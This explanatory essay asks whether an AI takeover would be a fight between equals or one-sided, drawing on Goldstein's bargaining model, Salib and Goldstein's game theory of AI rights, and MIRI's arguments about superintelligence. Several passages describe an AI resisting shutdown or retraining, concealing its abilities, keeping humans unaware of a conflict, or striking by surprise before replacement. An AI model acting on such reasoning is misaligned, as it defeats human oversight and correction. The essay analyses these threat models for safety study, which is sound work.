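# Peer conflict or one-sided AI takeover: would an advanced AI have to fight an equal?

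## What it means to fight on comparable terms

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This has not happened. People who think it could happen disagree about what sort of contest it would be, including whether the AI side would face an opponent able to beat it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AI and humanity as two powerful parties with different values competing for the same scarce resources. He uses a model that political scientists built for rival states to ask whether the two would fight or settle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect no such standoff. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI, and they discuss countering or containing one in *We'd Lose*, the online companion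 to the sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Someone could accept both views, because they concern AI at different levels of power. Goldstein confines his analysis to AI with human-level power and writes that strategic models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". As the gap in power widens, the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards zero, which leaves it little reason to settle. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI far above the human level. The remaining dispute is over which account fits an actual takeover attempt. That depends on whether AI systems would act while still inside what Goldstein calls a wide "middle" of the range of capabilities or only after they had moved beyond it.

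AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, roughly outlines how an AI might act once it has worked out that controlling the world would serve its aims. If it is weak, it might simply obey. If its power is about equal to ours, it might make deals. If it is capable enough, it might try to seize control. In this outline, the AI attempts a takeover only once it is more powerful than we are, so an AI that could wait would have good reason never to fight as an equal. The outline doesn't cover an AI that cannot wait, such as one that expects its developers to switch it off soon.

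### Terms

*Human-level AI* can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled human can do, such as debugging a large program or planning a supply route. Goldstein uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI that also has goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically (predict what others will decide and plan around it), and has a human-level degree of power.

Goldstein explains that last phrase as having the range of abilities that human beings have, but elsewhere he writes about AI capabilities that rival those of nation-states, and about AI systems whose collective power could match or exceed humanity's. These are three different standards. An AI with the abilities of one good engineer has, by itself, about as much chance against the rest of the world as that engineer does. To fight a state, let alone all of humanity, it would need numbers, resources or allies.

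AI systems may easily become numerous, because they can run as copies. A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model. Many copies can run at the same time from the same trained weights, which are the stored numbers that training produces. A firm that answers thousands of customers at once may be running hundreds of copies of one model.

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. A system that outdid the best physicists, negotiators and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess.

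An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Goldstein's early example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft trained to be sociable but that soon began to write racist and sexist posts. Tay was an embarrassment but didn't threaten anyone's control, so we can't tell how dangerous a system is just from knowing that it is misaligned.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A group whose AI could disable every rival's weapons before anyone could reply would have one. (Kaj Sotala's *major strategic advantage* is a smaller lead, enough to cause a catastrophe though not necessarily to win control.)

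In a *peer conflict*, each side has a real chance of winning and can inflict heavy losses on the other. In a *one-sided takeover*, the losing side never has a serious chance of stopping the takeover once it is under way. Such a takeover can be slow or bloodless. Some conflicts fit neither definition, such as when an AI tries to seize control and fails without ever having a real chance, or when the losing side had some chance of stopping its opponent but no way to hurt it.

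### "Peer" in defence studies

The idea of a peer opponent comes from American military planning after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal and its planners wondered who might become one. *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001), a study for the RAND Corporation, called the possible rise of a peer competitor probably the most important long-term planning challenge for the Department of Defense. The study uses "hegemon" for the dominant global power and "proto-peer" for a state that could become its peer. Its framework sets the proto-peer's ways of gathering power against the hegemon's ways of holding the proto-peer back. The hegemon may turn a neutral power into an enemy if it is too confrontational, or speed a competitor's growth if it is too conciliatory.

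A fuller definition of a peer is available only second-hand, in a draft article by the Wikipedia user Jasonkwe that quotes RAND. It defines a peer as a state or a collection of challengers with the power and the motive to confront the United States worldwide and for a sustained period, strongly enough to leave the outcome in doubt even if the United States musters its resources well and in time. A user's draft is weak evidence of RAND's exact wording. According to the same draft, experts do not agree on one definition, and the Defense Department has no formal definition of "near-peer".

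The last clause of the quoted wording is still useful because it counts an opponent as a peer only if the outcome would be in doubt even against a competent defence. A country that loses only because it mobilised late or because its allies quarrelled was evenly matched and wasted its strength. Humanity could lose to AI in this way, or because it was outmatched from the start. Better organisation might save it in the first case, but the second would need a different remedy.

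Analysts apply the labels "peer" and "near-peer" loosely. Writing for RAND, Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018), in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*, called China a peer competitor and denied that Russia was even a near-peer. They argued partly from economic size. In 2017 Russia's economy was $1.58 trillion, smaller than Canada's, compared with $12.24 trillion for China and $19.39 trillion for the United States. They also thought China can aspire to dominate the international order, while Russia can only hope to subvert it. Four years later another RAND publication, *Understanding a New Era of Strategic Competition* (Mazarr, Frederick and Crane, 2022), described both China and Russia as near-peer rivals. A US military paper, *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, also calls Russia a near-peer threat and mentions its large nuclear arsenal in the same sentence.

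Whether Russia counts as a peer seems to depend on whether one measures its industry or its nuclear arsenal. Dobbins and colleagues grant that the arsenal makes Russia largely immune to direct military coercion, however weak it is otherwise. The word "peer" covers both the chance of winning and the ability to hurt an opponent.

In RAND's terms, humanity today is the hegemon and AI is at most a proto-peer. But the comparison is imperfect, because the framework of Szayna and colleagues assumes the hegemon has time to respond while the other power grows. A proto-peer that grew fast enough could go from harmless to dominant and spend very little time as a peer.

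### Four conditions

Since "peer" runs several things together, it helps to separate them. The following list comes from neither Goldstein nor the defence literature. It is a working division made for the question of AI takeover. Two sides fight on comparable terms if:

1. neither side is nearly certain to win;
2. each can impose heavy costs on the other;
3. each can act as a unit;
4. both know that a conflict is under way.

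A side with one chance in five of winning still meets the first condition, which doesn't require even odds. The condition concerns the odds in a fight that both sides actually wage, as judged just before it starts.

The second condition concerns how much the winner would lose in the fight, whichever side wins. Goldstein's ant-hill example fails both conditions, because the ants can neither win nor make the walker regret stepping on the hill.

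On the third condition, the U.S. Army's field manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists "unity of command", meaning one responsible commander for every objective, among nine principles of war. Goldstein raises the same point as a challenge to his own thesis, asking how AI systems without a government could coordinate well enough to threaten humanity. He replies that they might form a government, or might manage without one, since they need only enough collective decision-making to gather the power to compete with human states. He adds that even poorly coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla campaign. The condition also applies to humans, who have no common government or single commander.

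The fourth is easy to overlook, because both sides in a war between states usually know they are at war. A U.S. Army manual describes what it considers an exception. According to the manual, China uses low levels of violence, including attacks in space and cyberspace, that provoke no significant military response. China then sees itself as at war with adversaries who do not think they are at war with China. The unaware side may slowly cede its interests "until it is too late to respond effectively". This is an American reading of Chinese intentions, and Beijing would presumably reject it, but one side could be unaware of a war whether or not the Army is right about China.

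A force can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Guerrillas may have no real prospect of beating the army sent against them but still inflict ruinous losses on the occupiers. Russia is in a similar position against the United States and its allies. Dobbins and colleagues describe it as outclassed economically and militarily by the coalition as a whole, but too dangerous to attack.

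A surprise coup shows another way that a side can meet one condition and fail another. A government may command far more troops than the officers plotting against it and would probably win an open battle, so the plotters avoid one. By the time the loyal regiments learn of the coup, the president is in custody and someone else is giving them orders. The government met the first condition but failed the fourth, so it never got to use its greater strength. An alliance that has strong combined forces but cannot agree on a response would fail the third condition, with much the same result.

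The earlier definition of a peer conflict uses only the first two conditions. The other two matter because they determine whether a side can turn its strength into an actual chance of winning. A side that stays divided or unaware for long enough loses its initial chance of winning.

The second condition may also work against the fourth. According to the U.S. Army, American military strength deters most adversaries from direct confrontation, so they turn to indirect means such as proxies, disinformation, and deniable cyberattacks. The Army calls this a paradox of deterrence, because being ready for a large war makes one less likely but makes irregular warfare more frequent. This doctrine is about states, and nobody has tested it on AI. But if the logic carries over, an AI that expected humans to be able to hurt it badly would have a strong motive to keep them from noticing the conflict. Evidence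 that humans could do serious harm to an AI would then be a poor sign that an open fight was coming.

### Who the opponent would be

"Would the AI face an equal?" has no single answer until someone names the opponent. There are at least three candidates.

The first opponent is humans alone, with their existing weapons, institutions and computers but no advanced AI working for them. Discussions often assume this opponent without saying so, as AISafety.info does when it argues that a superintelligence could win against "us". This opponent is the weakest of the three and perhaps the least realistic, since a world with AI capable of attempting a takeover would very likely have other AI systems that people already use for research and defence.

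The second possible opponent is humans with AI help. How much stronger they would be than humans alone depends as much on whether their AI systems would stay on the human side as on how capable those systems are compared with the attacker. Defenders whose AI tools are copies of the attacker cannot count on them, and if those tools defect, the humans are left without AI help, like the first opponent.

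Other AI systems are the third possible peer, but a balance between them might do people no good. Two AI systems with conflicting aims could be well matched, each able to ruin the other, with humans caught between them. All four conditions would then hold between the two systems, but none would hold between either system and humans. The systems might also strike a bargain, which need not protect anyone else.

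The makeup of the AI side varies too. Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical, less powerful agents acting together, and a union, corporation or government of different AI systems. A superintelligent agent fits awkwardly with his restriction to human-level power, unless it is short of resources. He also considers a civil war in which AI systems and humans relate to each other like two ethnic groups in one country. The sides in such a war might not divide neatly into humans and machines, and humanity as a whole might not be one of them.

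None of this settles whether an AI would want a takeover, since even an AI that could defeat every opponent on Earth might have no wish to. AISafety.info treats motive as a separate question, assuming it and asking whether the attempt could succeed. Goldstein also separates motive from power, listing conflicting goals and human-level power as distinct features of the systems he studies. His reasons for expecting conflict concern the goals. Developers cannot simply give a system its goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If those reasons are sound, they make an attempt more likely but do not change its chance of success. A chatbot that wanted to rule the world, for example, would still lack the resources to do it.

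## The bargaining model of war between AI and humanity

An AI with hostile goals and a real chance of winning might still prefer not to fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rivals can usually find some way of dividing them that leaves each better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war on this idea in 1995. In a July 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, Goldstein applies the model to AI and humanity. He thinks the two sides would have unusual trouble agreeing on a deal and trusting each other to keep it.

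### The range of possible deals

In the bargaining model, AI and humanity both want a pot of resources worth 1, such as the world's land, energy and computing power. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot. The winner would take what is left and the loser would get nothing.

The AI can then expect p(1 − d) from a war, and humanity can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Neither has a reason to settle for less. If a deal gives the AI a share x, humanity gets 1 − x, which has to be at least (1 − p)(1 − d). So both sides prefer the deal to war if x lies between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

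These limits mark out the *bargaining range*. Its width is exactly d, because d is what the two sides would lose by fighting and can share if they don't. (The preprint of Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is humanity's expected return from war.)

Suppose the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, so p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the original resources from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.40 and 0.60 is better for both sides than war.

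Now suppose the AI is almost certain to win and war would destroy little, with p = 0.98 and d = 0.02. The AI can expect about 0.960 from war, and humanity about 0.020. A deal is still possible if the AI's share is between 0.960 and 0.980, but that leaves humanity with only 2 to 4% of the total.

Whether people could live on that share depends on what is being divided. Farms alone take up about a third of the world's land, so 4% of the Earth would not feed today's population with current farming methods. But if the rest of the solar system is included, 2% of the total is far more than humanity owns now. The model doesn't cover how soon humanity would receive its share, and people would need food in the meantime.

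What each side already has also matters. Goldstein uses q for one side's share under the status quo, and that side prefers war to the status quo if its expected return from war is greater than q. AI systems own nothing today, so their q is zero. An AI with only a 5% chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of the pot could expect 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of the pot, so it would prefer war to the status quo. Humanity could avoid that war by giving the AI a very small share, but someone would have to make the offer.

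The model treats an even chance of getting everything as equal in value to getting half for certain. People who expected to die if they lost would probably prefer the certain half, and they would accept a worse deal to avoid the gamble. Their fear would widen the bargaining range, but only by adding deals that are worse for them.

### Disagreement about the odds

Even if a deal always exists, one explanation for war is that the two sides disagree about p so much that their minimum demands add up to more than the whole pot. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70%, and humans put the AI's chance at 40%. The AI won't take less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Humans think they would win 60% of the time, so they won't take less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The demands add up to 1.04, so no division can satisfy both sides.

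More generally, if the two sides agree on d, the bargaining range disappears once the AI's estimate of p exceeds humanity's by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points when a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, but only about 2 points when it would destroy 2%. A small misjudgement is therefore most dangerous when a war would destroy little, and an AI far stronger than its opponents could probably fight without destroying much.

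Goldstein gives several reasons to expect p to be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Some weapons harm only one side, such as nerve agents, which kill soldiers but don't damage data centres. States can often learn from earlier wars over the same territory, but humans and AI have never fought a war. Developers also have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and it may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it.

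Still, two sides can agree on the odds of a war that both find hard to predict. Goldstein accepts this, so he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from humans. Each side has an incentive to bluff, and a bluff works better when the other side has little to check it against. He also expects many humans to be overconfident, because they think of AI systems as tools that could never become real opponents.

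Such overconfidence could lead to war. If humans are certain they will win and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, they will insist on at least 80% of it. That leaves at most 20% for the AI, which would rather fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%.

The AI could correct the humans' mistake by showing them what it can do, but this may be hard to do safely. If it proved that it could break into a power grid, for example, the grid's engineers would fix the flaw it had used, and the AI would be weaker than before. A demonstration that humans could not undo might have to do so much damage that it started the war.

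### Power shifts

Even two sides that agree on p may fail to reach a deal if p is about to change. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep improving, which would raise their chance of winning. An AI could then reopen any deal it had accepted when weaker, and humans would know this when they made the deal.

A two-round example shows the problem. Suppose humanity and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each round, and the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. A war in the first round settles who gets both pots and destroys a fifth of each. If humanity fights in the first round, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.

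If humanity keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first round. By the second round the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, so it needs to concede only what humanity could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humanity. Humanity does better by striking first, even if the AI offers it everything in the first round.

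An early war is wasteful for both sides. The AI can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48 from it, so both would prefer a deal that gave humanity 1.2 over the two rounds and the AI 0.8. But under that deal the AI would have to hand over 0.2 in the second round, when it could force humanity down to 0.08. Humans have no way to hold the AI to its promise, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*.

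This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the stronger AI split the savings from avoiding a second-round war evenly with humanity, humanity would get 0.18 in that round, and peace would be worth up to 1.18 to it. If the AI's chance of winning in the first round were 0.35 instead of 0.3, an early war would be worth only 1.04 to humanity, less than the most it could get from peace. So even in the model, an AI's growing power doesn't make preventive war inevitable. The danger is greatest when humans have good odds now but expect very poor ones soon.

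Goldstein thinks that AI could cause such a shift. Models tend to improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, but they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly. AI systems may also help build better AI systems, which could speed up progress. He cites later work by Fearon to explain why sudden jumps are especially dangerous. Rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting their deal when power shifts gradually, but a jump leaves them no time to do so. His historical cases include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would have changed the balance of power between them.

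Some deals would shift power between the two sides. If an AI agreed to let humans install an off-switch, it would become weaker once the switch was installed, and humans could then demand more. Allowing an AI to improve itself would weaken humans relative to the AI. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a little of it would cause some of the power shift that humans fear.

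A preventive strike also requires humans to see the shift coming and to act together before it is over. The AI may work out that humans are about to strike and try to act first.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how a war would escalate more than how it would start. Human enemies often hold back in some ways, such as by not using nuclear weapons. They can do this without a treaty if there is an obvious line that each side expects the other to respect. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines *focal points*. For example, if you ask several people to pick the same positive number without talking to each other, most choose 1 because it stands out.

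In Goldstein's version of the problem, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Focal points can give each side that confidence.

Many of the usual limits on war would be missing between humans and AI. The ban on killing civilians works partly because each side has civilians of its own to protect, and an AI may have none. It may also have no cities, and its data centres may be in human cities, so humans could not bomb them without killing their own people. Biological weapons would threaten humans but not the AI.

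A war without such limits could be terrible, but if both sides knew this in advance, it might help keep the peace. A larger d widens the bargaining range, so the two sides can disagree more about p and still have a deal that both prefer to war. Nuclear deterrence relies on a similar fear. The missing focal points are therefore a stronger reason to expect a war to go badly than to expect one to start.

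Goldstein suggests remedies for all three problems. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he wants better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, and wargames that include AI. For power shifts, he proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To create focal points, humans might give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. They might also borrow the physicist Leo Szilard's idea for nuclear war and publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a particular computer cluster. It isn't clear why an AI that could copy itself elsewhere would care much about losing one cluster.

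### The Attack/Ignore game

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Goldstein, uses a starker model in which each side can only attack the other or ignore it. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and the article is about how the law shapes what humans and AI systems can expect from each other.

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares only 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it. Courts and police would back the owner. An AI that could reason about its situation would expect this and might try to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein therefore count shutdown and retraining as attacks by humans, and anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals as an attack by AI. They assume that any attack by either side would aim for permanent victory,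 since a partial attack would invite a counterattack.

The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humanity attacks | Humanity ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humanity 0 |
| **AI ignores humanity** | AI 0, humanity 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this model, the AI and humanity face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if they ignore each other than if they both attack. But if humanity attacks, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humanity. If humanity ignores it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humanity. The AI does better to attack either way, and so does humanity, so they both attack and get 1,000 each.

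Salib and Goldstein write that the exact payoffs don't matter, only how they compare. That comparison rests on assumptions, including that attackers have an advantage over defenders, which makes attacking better than waiting. If a war between two attackers were so destructive that each would rather surrender than fight it, the game would become chicken, in which each side wants to back down if it expects the other to press on. Salib and Goldstein say that other games are possible, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the best-known model and partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their claim that conflict is the default therefore depends partly on that choice.

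They also treat each side as a single player, even though there are billions of humans and could be many AI systems. They argue that AI copies with identical goals might act as one decision-maker if able to coordinate. For humans, they rely on the law to get millions of people to behave in roughly the same way.

Finally, the game is about AI with *moderate power*, which is close to what Goldstein calls human-level power. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but also runs a real risk if it tries.

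### Property and contracts for AI

Humans might try to escape the dilemma by promising not to delete AI systems, but Salib and Goldstein think such a promise would be too fragile. In their example, humans keep the AI working mostly for them but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and humans are content because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

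This works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to share. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have too little to share, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans could also withdraw the protection whenever it became burdensome, and the AI would know that.

A contract in which each side promised not to attack would be no better, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

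Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it, or else its owner could threaten it into accepting bad terms. Each trade in their model gives each side 3. That is far less than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack, but such an attack can happen only once, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

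This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the players are patient enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. Frequent trading would lower the discount per trade, since less time would pass between trades. But a small risk at each trade that the other side will end the arrangement has the same effect as impatience, and an AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would think that risk was larger.

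Trust is a problem even for patient players. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the game with contracts, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. The players need less trust when trade is worth more. If trade would eventually bring each side a payoff of 10,000, a side does better to trade if it thinks the other is at least 17% likely to trade too. At 6,000, the threshold rises to 50%. At 5,001, just above the point where trade becomes worth more than attack, a side would have to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would itself show that humans intended to cooperate.

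They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies give the idea some support, but neither group in them was about to become vastly more powerful than the other. In the AI case, the prospect of such a shift is what threatens peace.

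The most obvious danger of the proposal is that an AI could use its earnings to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They admit that delay could make things worse, because humans might have some chance against the AI at the start and none after it has spent years getting rich. They propose making the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people, but this condition would protect people only as long as humans could still enforce it.

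### Trading with an AI that could win

Salib and Goldstein think trade could keep the peace for quite a long time even after an AI became strong enough to win a war. Their argument uses *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some jobs to others. An AI that was better than people at both scientific research and server maintenance might still pay people to maintain its servers, because every hour it spent on maintenance would be an hour lost to research. It would prefer war only if it could win with almost no losses, before humans could wreck the things it wanted, or if it had nothing left to gain from human work.

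Some people who doubt that an AI would attempt a takeover go further. They argue that it is a mistake to ask only whether the AI could win easily. It would compare what it could get by taking over with what it could get by working, trading and growing rich within the law. Wars are wasteful, and even a strong side might lose. As humans become weaker, a takeover gets cheaper, but it also gets less useful, because weak humans are no threat and own less that is worth taking. (They usually add that AI systems would compete with each other and would find it hard to act as one.)

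This argument is right that an easy victory is not by itself a reason to attack. In the bargaining model, any war that destroys something leaves room for a better deal. But it matters how much the war would destroy. An AI that expected to collect energy from the whole sun might barely notice its losses from a war on Earth. Even a 50-year setback could be a small delay in a project lasting millions of years. The AI might still prefer a deal in principle, but humans could bargain for at most what they could make it lose by fighting. If that loss were tiny, their share would be too, and a small misunderstanding could then be enough to prevent any deal.

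Even humans too weak to fight a strong AI themselves could threaten it by building another AI that had different goals and was able to fight it. The strong AI would therefore have a reason to control what humans did with their computers, even if it had no interest in their land. It could try to negotiate limits with them, as states have done with nuclear weapons, but it would have to be sure that nobody was cheating.

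Property rights also depend on who enforces the law. Throughout history, rulers with armies have seized the property of people without armies. If AI systems came to own most of the world's capital within a few years but had no say in government, human governments would be tempted to tax it away or confiscate it. The AI systems might want weapons to protect their property, and if they got them, human property would depend on their goodwill. People who expect trade to last reply that future institutions would grow out of present ones and keep many of their protections. That seems more likely if the change is slow enough for the institutions to adapt.

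A temporary lead is probably the hardest problem for the trade argument. An AI might be stronger than humanity this year but expect developers to replace it next year with a system that had different goals. Getting rich slowly would then be no use to it. It would have to act while it still had the advantage, and it might do better by surprise than by negotiating and revealing its goals. Humans could try to offer it something that would still hold after it was replaced, such as a promise to devote some resources to its goals. But they would have to make the promise quickly, and the AI would have to believe that they would keep it after switching it off.

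### How long the middle would last

These models of conflict work best while AI is in the middle range of capabilities, which Goldstein thinks is wide. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful systems to predominate in the short and medium term. Critics object that the range around human level may be narrow, because there is no obvious reason for AI progress to slow at that level.

Salib and Goldstein partly answer this, because their argument depends on whether an AI has something to lose from war and something to gain from trade. An AI could be more intelligent than any human and still need people to run its power stations. The middle range is therefore wider than it would be if it depended on intelligence alone.

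The time available for a deal could still be short. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.9 over ten years, governments would have time to measure the change, argue about it and try several times to reach a deal. If it rose that far in three months, the change might be complete before they agreed on what was happening.

A short middle period would also weaken the case for contracts. As Salib and Goldstein note, trade keeps the peace in their model only if the number of rounds isn't fixed. Suppose both sides know that after a certain date the AI will have nothing to gain from humans and nothing to fear from them. Just before that date, humans can get 3 from one more trade or 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so they do better to attack. The AI can predict this, so it does better to attack a little earlier. Humans can predict that too, and the same reasoning leads back to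 the first trade. Real players seldom reason through so many steps, and nobody would know the exact date. But if both sides came to believe the date was only months away, each would have much less reason to be patient.

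## Whether superior ability or numbers would decide the outcome

The bargaining models take the AI's chance of winning a war as given. If that chance were close to 100%, the fight would fail the first condition for comparable terms, that neither side is nearly certain to win. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could have such an advantage because it would be far better than people at inventing and planning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI no more able than a skilled person could also defeat humanity if enough copies were running.

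### From intelligence to victory

The argument from superintelligence has three premises. Greater intelligence would give an AI better technology and strategy, the gap between it and humans could be very large, and physical and industrial limits would not slow it down enough to save humanity.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supports the first premise with a list of "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The AI could do research that improved its own abilities, break into software around the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and develop new weapons. It could also plan well enough not to attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop.

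Whether a fight would be balanced depends most on the AI's ability to plan, because an AI that could judge its chances would know whether to wait. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that a superintelligence "will not offer a fair fight" but would conceal its abilities until it could strike decisively.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, gives their main reasons. A superintelligence could use strategies based on science that humans have not discovered yet. It could also think thousands of times faster than a person, remember far more and copy itself in minutes.

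MIRI asks readers to picture an advanced AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never stop working and think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. They would do about 190 years of thinking in one week and a thousand years in a little over five weeks. A thousand years is roughly the time between an 11th-century army and a 21st-century one.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains the estimate that a computer could think 10,000 times faster than a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster.

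This is an estimate of what hardware might allow, and no existing AI system works this way. Forecasts for particular systems are much lower. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI, predicts that superintelligent systems at the end of 2027 will think about 50 times faster than humans. At that speed, a week of work equals about a year of human thought, which is a large advantage but far less than two centuries.

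### How large the gap could be

MIRI gives several reasons to think AI would not stop at the human level. Evolution could not easily give us larger brains, because a much wider birth canal would interfere with walking, but developers can connect ten times as many chips. AI has also passed human experts quickly in some fields. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and became far stronger than any human player in three days.

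Go is a favourable case for AI, however. A program can play millions of games against itself inside a computer, where the rules never change and the result is always clear. Nobody has a simulator that good for wars or for most of biology. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training show how fast a machine can learn when practice is almost unlimited, but an AI trying to take over the world would get very little practice.

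The essay *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of intelligence. According to the essay, the range from very low to very high human IQ, about 90 points, corresponds to a hundredfold difference in effective training compute, so each tenfold increase would add about 45 points. An AI with an IQ of 3,000, a figure some people on the forum have suggested, would need more than 60 tenfold increases, which may be physically impossible.

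An IQ of 3,000 has no clear meaning, since IQ tests rank people against each other. But under the essay's own conversion, a system with a hundred times the effective compute of one that matched the most able people would be as far above those people as they are above the least able. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. The logarithm therefore rules out the most extreme claims about superintelligence, but it is little help in judging whether humans could beat one.

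Other sceptics argue that better judgement has diminishing returns. An AI whose predictions improve from 90% to 99% correct avoids nine mistakes in every hundred. Improving again to 99.9% avoids less than one more, although it may be just as hard.

In a long plan, raising an AI's reliability at each step from 99% to 99.9% can improve its chance of success more than raising it from 90% to 99%. If a plan has 100 steps and every step has to work, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has about one chance in 38,000 of completing it. At 99% its chance is about 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%. Real plans allow some mistakes, which makes the difference smaller. They also depend on things that no AI could predict, however intelligent, such as which official happens to read a suspicious report.

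### Experiments and factories

The strongest objection to the speed argument is that experiments and construction take time, even for an AI that thinks very fast. MIRI accepts that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster.

Suppose people would need nine years of thinking and one year of tests to develop a weapon. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the tests would still take a year, so the whole project would go about ten times faster. If the tests took five of the ten years, it would go only about twice as fast. Beyond a certain point, extra speed of thought makes almost no difference, and the AI's lead depends on how much testing it can avoid.

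MIRI thinks the AI could avoid most of the delay from physical tests. Programmers at Google test several designs a day because testing is cheap for them. Engineers who build space probes rely on careful planning and simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. Every test would be slow compared with the thinking of a very fast AI, so it would plan and simulate as the space engineers do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it could learn more from existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining doubts and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If these methods cut the year of tests to five weeks, the project would go about a hundred times faster.

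Kraus agrees that such methods could bring very large gains, but doubts that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. This seems right, but an AI could look for the weapons that need the fewest tests rather than try to shorten every project. Humans would then have to defend against whichever one it found.

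Even a tenfold increase in the pace of technological progress would matter. Some researchers expect about a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can replace human scientists. If an AI could keep that progress to itself, it would be 18 years ahead after two years. Humanity might be able to fight an opponent with an 18-year lead, depending on what the opponent had built.

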